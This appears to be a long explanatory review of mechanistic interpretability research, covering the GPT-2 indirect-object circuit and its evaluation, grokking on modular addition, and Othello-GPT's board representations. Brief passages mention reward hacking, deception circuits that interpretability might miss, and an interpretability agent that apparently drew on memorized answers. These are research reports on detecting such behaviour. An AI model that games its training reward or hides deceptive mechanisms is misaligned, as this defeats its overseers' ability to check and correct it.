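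Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Some of the recovery probably has a simpler cause, which is that the negative name movers pushed less hard after the knockout. One of them, head 7 in layer 10, began to favour "Mary". *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) calls this head a copy-suppression head, following later work by McDougall and colleagues. Such a head lowers the score of a word that earlier layers are already predicting, so it has less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

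The backups are a problem for anyone who uses ablation to find out which parts of a model matter. A researcher who knocked out the name movers and looked only at the model's answers would have concluded that those heads were unimportant.

### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. *F*(*C*) is the average logit difference when the researchers knock out every head outside the circuit *C*, and *F*(*M*) is the average for the full model, *M*.

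*Faithfulness* requires |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|, the gap between the full model's average logit difference and the circuit's, to be small. The model's logit difference was 3.56 and the IOI circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit recovered 87% of it.

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every subset *K* of the circuit,

|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| should be small.

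Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who finds only one has a faithful explanation. If the researcher then removes that circuit, nothing is left of the explanation, but the model can still do the task with the other circuit.

*Minimality* requires every head to be useful. For each head *v*, there should be some set *K* of other heads such that removing *v* along with *K* gives clearly different performance from removing *K* alone. All 26 heads passed, though the threshold was low, at 1% of the original logit difference. For two of the backup heads, performance changed only from 0.45 to 0.41.

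Completeness was the hardest criterion to meet. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check. The circuit did well when the team removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. The team then ran a greedy search, adding one head at a time to a subset to make the mismatch as large as possible. The search found mismatches of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what the subsets had in common.

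The team also built a naive circuit from the main classes, without the backups or the negative name movers. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the model's, so it was at least as faithful as the full circuit. Random and class-by-class removals showed that the naive circuit was incomplete. The full circuit had passed those tests, but under the greedy search the two did about equally badly. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

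### Predicting errors, and what the circuit omits

If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. The team tested this by adding a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part where John gives something away. The share of sentences in which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong answer, "John", rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the share to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the rise.

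This is a real prediction from the circuit, but Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found such simple examples without it. They also didn't fully understand why the examples worked.

The largest omission is the MLP layers, which process each position separately. The circuit contains only attention heads, and the team left every MLP running in its main tests. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all the later ones brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the wrong name scored higher than the right one. The "87% of the performance" figure was therefore measured with all the MLPs working, and nobody had explained what they contributed.

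### When both names repeat

The three-step procedure gives no answer when both names repeat, but GPT-2 small still usually prefers the right one. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the original circuit did better than the full model on such sentences.

| Times "Mary" appears | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit |
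|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The knockout procedure caused this. The original circuit has no connections from a second "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads, because the original sentences never repeated her name. The procedure therefore cut off information about Mary's repetition, which the full model still receives. Only the information about John's repetition remained, and it pointed the circuit to the right answer.

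Nainani and colleagues then looked for new circuits for these sentences and found that the model reused all 26 heads and all the original connections, and needed 10 more connections for each extra "Mary". The original connections made up 92% of the circuit for two Marys and 85% of the circuit for three. This is good evidence that the heads do similar work outside the original templates, but the three-step procedure does not explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. One previous-token head seems to favour whichever name came first.

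### How the test affects the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices researchers make when measuring faithfulness, including what value replaces an activation and whether to replace a head's whole output or only what it sends along one connection. Each of the seven earlier papers it compares used a different combination. Wang and colleagues, for instance, described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by replacing whole outputs. This is a looser test because unlisted connections between the circuit's heads stay active.

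In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the same 26 heads at 0.956 with mean ablation but only 0.644 with replacement activations from individual three-name sentences. An activation from a single sentence can bring in the wrong names, while an average contains no particular name. Miller and colleagues argued that the choice of ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform, so neither score is the "true" one.

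The size of a circuit also depends on the standard it has to meet, so a claim that "the circuit has 26 heads" means little without the test used. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an automated method needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness on IOI in an ordinary model, 4,000 for 90%, and 16,000 for 95%. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) addresses a narrower question, how few heads are sufficient on its own test. Three were enough in GPT-2 small at a threshold of 0.9, and two were enough in each of five models of the same size that another group had trained from different random starting points.

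### Does the circuit explain the model's mistakes?

For safety, the cases where a model goes wrong are often the most interesting. Using mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On most of the other sentences the model got wrong, the circuit chose the correct name. Errors make up less than 1% of the data, so this mismatch barely affects an average score.

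Some of the gap exists because errors tend to be close calls, where a small disturbance can change the answer. But on IOI the gap remained when the researchers compared errors with equally close correct answers. When they restored 63 omitted combinations of head and position, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced on new sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, and it still reproduced almost as many correct answers as before. Most of the mistakes therefore came from parts of the model that the original analysis had left out.

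Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, also studied failures on IOI but reported an accuracy of only 79.7%. They mistakenly presented this as consistent with the original paper, which reported 99.3%. The two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues compared only the logits of the two names, while Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write freely and counted any first word other than the correct name, such as "the" or "her", as a failure. The original paper also found that the correct name had an average probability of only 49%, so about half the probability went to other words.

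Most of the failures in the 2026 audit involved one object. When John gave someone "the keys", the model failed 93.3% of the time, against 7.5% for the other objects. The researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many *features*, only a few of which are active at once. The feature most strongly associated with failure had the label "cryptographic keys". Removing it did not help, and accuracy on these sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. In four repeats with other random sentences, a different feature was most strongly associated with failure each time. These results do not support an explanation based on the label, that the model confused two meanings of "key". The model may just tend to continue "gave the keys to" with a word like "the", although the audit did not test this.

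### An AI agent that already knew the answer

The IOI circuit has also become a test for AI systems that do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, two of them for IOI. The agent designed experiments such as patching and proposed a role for each component. GPT-5 then judged how well these roles matched the published ones, and the agent seemed competitive with human experts.

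However, when the researchers simply asked Claude about the IOI circuit, it listed the heads by layer and number along with their roles. Its list of duplicate-token heads included two that Wang and colleagues had not classified that way. To test whether the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed random noise into its experimental results. Its accuracy dropped substantially once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was using the evidence to some extent. Its stable performance at lower noise levels could have come from memory or from recognizing the real results despite the noise.

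Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. By this measure, the human grouping of the IOI heads scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groupings and 0.03 for the agent's average attempt. This supports Wang and colleagues' original classes of heads with a method they had not used. However, it tests only whether the heads belong together, not whether their job is described correctly.

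### Did circuit analysis scale?

Wang and colleagues also briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up. A small set of heads again had most of the direct effect on the logits, but some did not attend to either name. Tracing circuits by hand through much larger models would have taken too long, so researchers automated the search.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability from November 2026, describe the main methods. Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC), which Arthur Conmy, one of the IOI authors, introduced with colleagues in 2023, works backwards from the output. It patches one connection at a time and deletes those that make little difference. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once:

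effect of a connection ≈ (gradient of the score) · (normal activation − patched activation)

The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in what the connection carries. EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, but its estimate can be wrong when effects are large or depend on each other.

Circuits found automatically can also be poor explanations. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used edge attribution patching (EAP) to find indirect object identification (IOI) circuits with 5% of GPT-2's connections and tested them on several sentence types. No faithfulness score was above 0.42, even on the type of sentence used to find the circuit.

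Some of the IOI findings seem to carry over to larger models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) analyses six models, including versions of LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. It looks in two places, the repeated name and the end of the sentence, for a small set of directions in the activations that control the answer, rather than for individual heads. In five of the models, removing these directions at one place left much of the ability to pick the right name, while removing them at both brought it close to chance. These are the same two places where the S-inhibition heads read and write in GPT-2 small.

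The most ambitious attempt to scale up is the *attribution graph*, which Anthropic introduced in 2025 and applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLPs, built from features that people can often interpret. They then draw a graph for a single prompt, showing which active features influenced which others and how strongly. According to Moghadasi and Ghaderi's summary, Anthropic used these methods and reported evidence that the model plans ahead when writing poetry and shares concepts between languages.

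Attribution graphs cover the MLPs, which the IOI circuit left out, but they hold the attention patterns fixed. For the sentence about Mary and John, a graph could show information about "Mary" reaching the output, but not why the name movers attend to "Mary", which depends partly on the S-inhibition heads. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so a general claim about a behaviour needs many graphs.

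The review is mostly negative about scaling. Barez and colleagues write that the field has found real circuits, but that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour and that fine-grained methods can be impractical for frontier models. Training the replacement features for a 9-billion-parameter model can already take thousands of GPU-hours. Many recent models also route each input through only a few of their many specialised MLPs, called experts. Patching one layer can change which experts later layers use, which makes the patch's effect harder to interpret.

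They also warn against drawing safety conclusions from a replacement model, since two networks can give the same outputs in different ways. If researchers search the replacement for a circuit that produces deception and find none, the original model may still contain one.

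## Two small models trained from scratch on modular addition and Othello

GPT-2 learned from web text, so nobody can list every sentence it might have to complete or say exactly what it should compute for each one. The other two Kigali papers avoid this problem by studying small transformers trained from scratch, one on modular addition and one on the board game Othello. In both tasks, a short program can compute the right answer for any input, so researchers can check an explanation of the network much more strictly than they could for GPT-2.

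### A network that learned addition late

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, on which 0 follows 112. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which is past 112, so the answer is 130 − 113 = 17. The team trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

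The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on unseen pairs, so it seemed to have memorized the training set. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). This late jump is called grokking, and the team wanted to know what had changed inside the network.

### Addition as rotation

The network turned out to use trigonometry. It places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* is the frequency. Adding *b* then means rotating by a further angle *wb*. The calculation has three steps:

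1. The embedding, the table that gives each input number its starting vector, supplies the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine them into the sine and cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*), using identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights rotate back by *wc*, which gives cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This equals 1 when *c* is correct and is smaller otherwise.

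The network does this for five frequencies and adds up the results:

score of *c* = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

It needs several frequencies because a wrong answer can score almost as well as the right one on a single circle. Take 50 + 80 again, and compare the correct answer, 17, with the wrong answer 25. At frequency 14, each step of one covers 14/113 of a full turn. The two answers are eight steps apart, and 8 × 14 = 112, so 25 is only 1/113 of a turn away from 17 on this circle. The other frequencies separate them:

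| Frequency | Score of 17 | Score of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 |

The real network gives the five frequencies somewhat different weights, but the principle is the same.

### Checking the algorithm

The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits across all pairs and all possible answers. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the formula's values, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

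Ablations gave similar results. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. When the team removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five sines and five cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

The explanation also covers most individual neurons. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy. This account is much more complete than the one for indirect object identification, which left the MLPs unexplained, but it describes a far smaller network that does only one task.

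### Watching the circuit form

Because the team knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before the sudden change in behaviour. *Restricted loss* keeps only the five key frequencies in the logits and measures how well the network would do with the rotation algorithm alone. *Excluded loss* removes those frequencies and measures how well the network could do on the training pairs by memorization alone.

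| Phase | Epochs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall, while test loss and restricted loss stay high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly and the weights shrink sharply |

During the long middle phase, the network's answers hardly change, but it relies less and less on memorization. Training includes *weight decay*, which constantly pushes the weights to be smaller. Once the rotation circuit works, the memorized answers are no longer needed, and weight decay removes them. Test accuracy jumps during this cleanup, after the circuit has formed.

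The team hoped such measures could eventually warn developers of abrupt changes in larger models, such as the sudden appearance of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. These two measures could not have done so, because nobody knew which five frequencies to track until training had finished. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all evidence for such early warnings is still retrospective, and nobody has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking apply to the training of large language models.

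### Other algorithms and the cause of the delay

Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small changes in architecture or training can lead a network to learn an algorithm other than rotation for modular addition. The "clock" is the rotation algorithm. In the "pizza" algorithm, the network averages the two points on the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. This works badly when the two points are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where the lines for different sums cross. High accuracy therefore does not reveal which algorithm a network uses, even on a task this simple.

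Most explanations of the delay involve weight decay. The networks in the original study never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularization (a penalty or restriction that discourages overfitting), and they showed no delay when trained on enough data. Barez and colleagues describe an account by Varma and colleagues in which a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing circuit, and weight decay favours the generalizing circuit because that circuit is more efficient. Experiments later confirmed two new effects that the account predicted. In "ungrokking", a network loses its ability to generalize, and in "semi-grokking", it generalizes late and only partially.

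*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) turns a similar idea into a formula. After memorization, weight decay shrinks the weights exponentially, so the delay should grow in proportion to

log(*V*_mem / *V*_post)

where *V*_mem measures the size of the weights in the memorizing solution and *V*_post their size in the generalizing one. Modular multiplication fits this well. Memorizing it took weights about 2.5 times as large by this measure as memorizing addition, and the delay was about 3.5 times as long. On another task, sparse parity, memorizing did not require larger weights, and accuracy on training and test data rose together. To use the formula as a forecast, however, researchers would need to know *V*_post before the network had generalized.

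*Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that weight decay alone is not enough for the network to generalize. They say weight decay spreads the embeddings of the numbers evenly, but the network also needs training pairs close to every test pair. They could limit test accuracy by choosing which pairs to train on. They also proposed a simpler progress measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, and found that it closely tracked the test loss. That distance would also fall if weight decay merely shrank all the embeddings, so the match is weak evidence that even spacing causes the test loss to fall.

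The delay also depends on the architecture. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), limiting how large the network's internal vectors could grow, or how flexibly it could route information, greatly shortened the delay and sometimes removed it. A network can therefore learn modular addition without grokking. Grokking seems to happen when a network is free to memorize first and something later penalizes memorization.

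### A model that saw only moves

Othello is a harder test because the correct answer depends on a board the model never sees. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

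In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was an arbitrary token for one of the 60 playable squares, and the input didn't indicate which squares were neighbours or that there were two colours. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorized games, the team trained another model, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate was still 0.02%.

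These figures count only the model's top prediction. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability the model gives to illegal moves and found that it increases during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which were small two-layer networks, had error rates as low as 1.7%. A nonlinear probe might compute the board itself from simpler information, so the team also trained probes on a network with random weights. There the nonlinear probes were wrong on about 25% of squares, hardly better than the linear ones. The low error rate therefore depended mostly on what the model had learned in training.

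To test whether the model used this information, the team edited it. They chose a square and gradually adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as a different colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. The model could not have memorized the right moves for those boards, so this is some of the best evidence that it uses the represented board to choose its moves.

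### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. When they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was, their linear probes were 99.6% accurate, compared with 75.0% when they used black and white. The earlier failure had seemed to be a problem for interpretability because many of the field's methods assume that networks represent features as directions.

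The new labels suit the task because the model has to predict moves for both players under the same rules. They also explain the earlier failure, since a black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" one move later, so the direction that indicates black reverses every turn. A linear probe can't account for this reversal, but a nonlinear one can combine whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is.

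Editing also became simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream was enough to change a disc's colour, with 0.10 errors on average. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors.

A high probe score can still mislead if much of the answer is obvious from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor, the score achievable from a chosen set of simple inputs, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. The result is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

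(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, one simple baseline is to always guess the most likely state of each square at that point in the game, which gave Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg 61.8% accuracy. The maximum is 100%, because the list of moves fully determines the board. The best linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closes 99% of the gap between 61.8% and 100%, and the one for black and white closes only 35%. A baseline that used more of the input would be higher and would lower both percentages.

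### What the board does not explain

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg often found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. This suggests that the model doesn't always work out the board before the moves. Late in a game most squares are full, and the model may have shortcuts for judging the few empty ones. Editing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it probably uses both the board and the shortcuts.

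In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied how the model turns the board into moves. They found that short rules describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 fairly well, leaving more than half unexplained. A typical rule says that one square is empty, the next one along a diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine", which makes the empty square a legal move. When the team switched off the neurons for one such pattern, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 0.057 on average, compared with 0.031 when a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore capture part of how the model predicts moves, but the model also has other ways to find the same moves.

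### Two tests of a world model

Two papers from 2025 reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether such models have a *world model*, an internal representation of the state of the process that generates the data. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard concluded that the models had learned the layout of the board.

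Their main test took the final-layer activations of two models on the same games, found the linear map that best aligned them, and measured how similar they were. Scores ranged from 69% to 97%. This shows that different models learn similar representations, but not that they represent the board, because the test did not read the board from the activations. The models had also trained on only 20,000 games, and their predictions on random games were still illegal 27% to 38% of the time, so they can hardly have shared an accurate board. Some more direct evidence for the layout came from the models' representations of individual squares. In the examples shown, the square most similar to the predicted move was next to it on the board.

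Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model uses the board when it learns something new. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on a small number of games with these labels. They repeated this with many sets of labels and compared the model's predictions on other games. Two scores summarize the results, with 1 as the best possible value for each:

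- The *same-board score* is high if the model gives the same prediction for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board.
- The *different-board score* is high if the model does not keep giving the same prediction for different boards.

The researchers compared models that had already learned to predict Othello moves with untrained ones.

| Architecture | Same-board score, untrained → pretrained | Different-board score, untrained → pretrained |
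|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

Pretraining made every architecture worse at telling different boards apart. Four of them became better at recognising the same board, but the transformer did not. The models seemed to group boards by their legal next moves, and tended to make similar predictions for different boards that allowed the same moves. Mamba models fine-tuned to write out the whole board often got it wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

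These results are compatible with the editing experiments, which show that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to predict the next move. The test by Vafa and colleagues shows which features a model relies on when it has only a few examples of a new task. To predict moves, a model must work out which ones are legal, so legality may be more prominent than the board by the last layer. CCS had a similar weakness, since it tended to find the most prominent consistent feature. The alignment scores from Yuan and Søgaard are inconclusive, because two models could also look alike if both grouped boards by legal moves.

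The training data also matters. According to Cao and colleagues, earlier work by Vafa and others found that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games could treat a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another that led to the same board. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so predicting their moves depends less on knowing the rules. There were also only about 140,000 championship games, which gave that model fewer examples to learn the rules from.

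### Work from 2026

Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" and "understand" mean. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) say in *MetaOthello* that interpretability researchers have largely settled on the narrow meaning of "world model", a representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state. Othello-GPT has a world model in this sense, but that doesn't settle whether it "understands" Othello. The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello results to support a qualified claim that language models understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts this claim if understanding means using such a representation within its own domain, but points out that a system can reason well with one model of the world and still lack a way to acquire another.

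Chawla and colleagues also trained transformers on two versions of Othello at once. In one, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, so the same moves can lead to different boards. The transformers did not keep a separate representation for each game. Probes trained on one game could edit the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own probes. In another experiment, the second game had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. After a single rotation, the two representations had a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way. This suggests that the representation depends more on the game's structure than on the particular tokens.

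Cao and colleagues tested whether illegal moves can be detected from a model's activations. Linear probes trained on labelled examples accurately separated legal from illegal moves. A second detector, which needs no labelled violations, measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it scored the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using features from a sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%. Even then, a detector that caught most illegal moves would also flag many legal ones.
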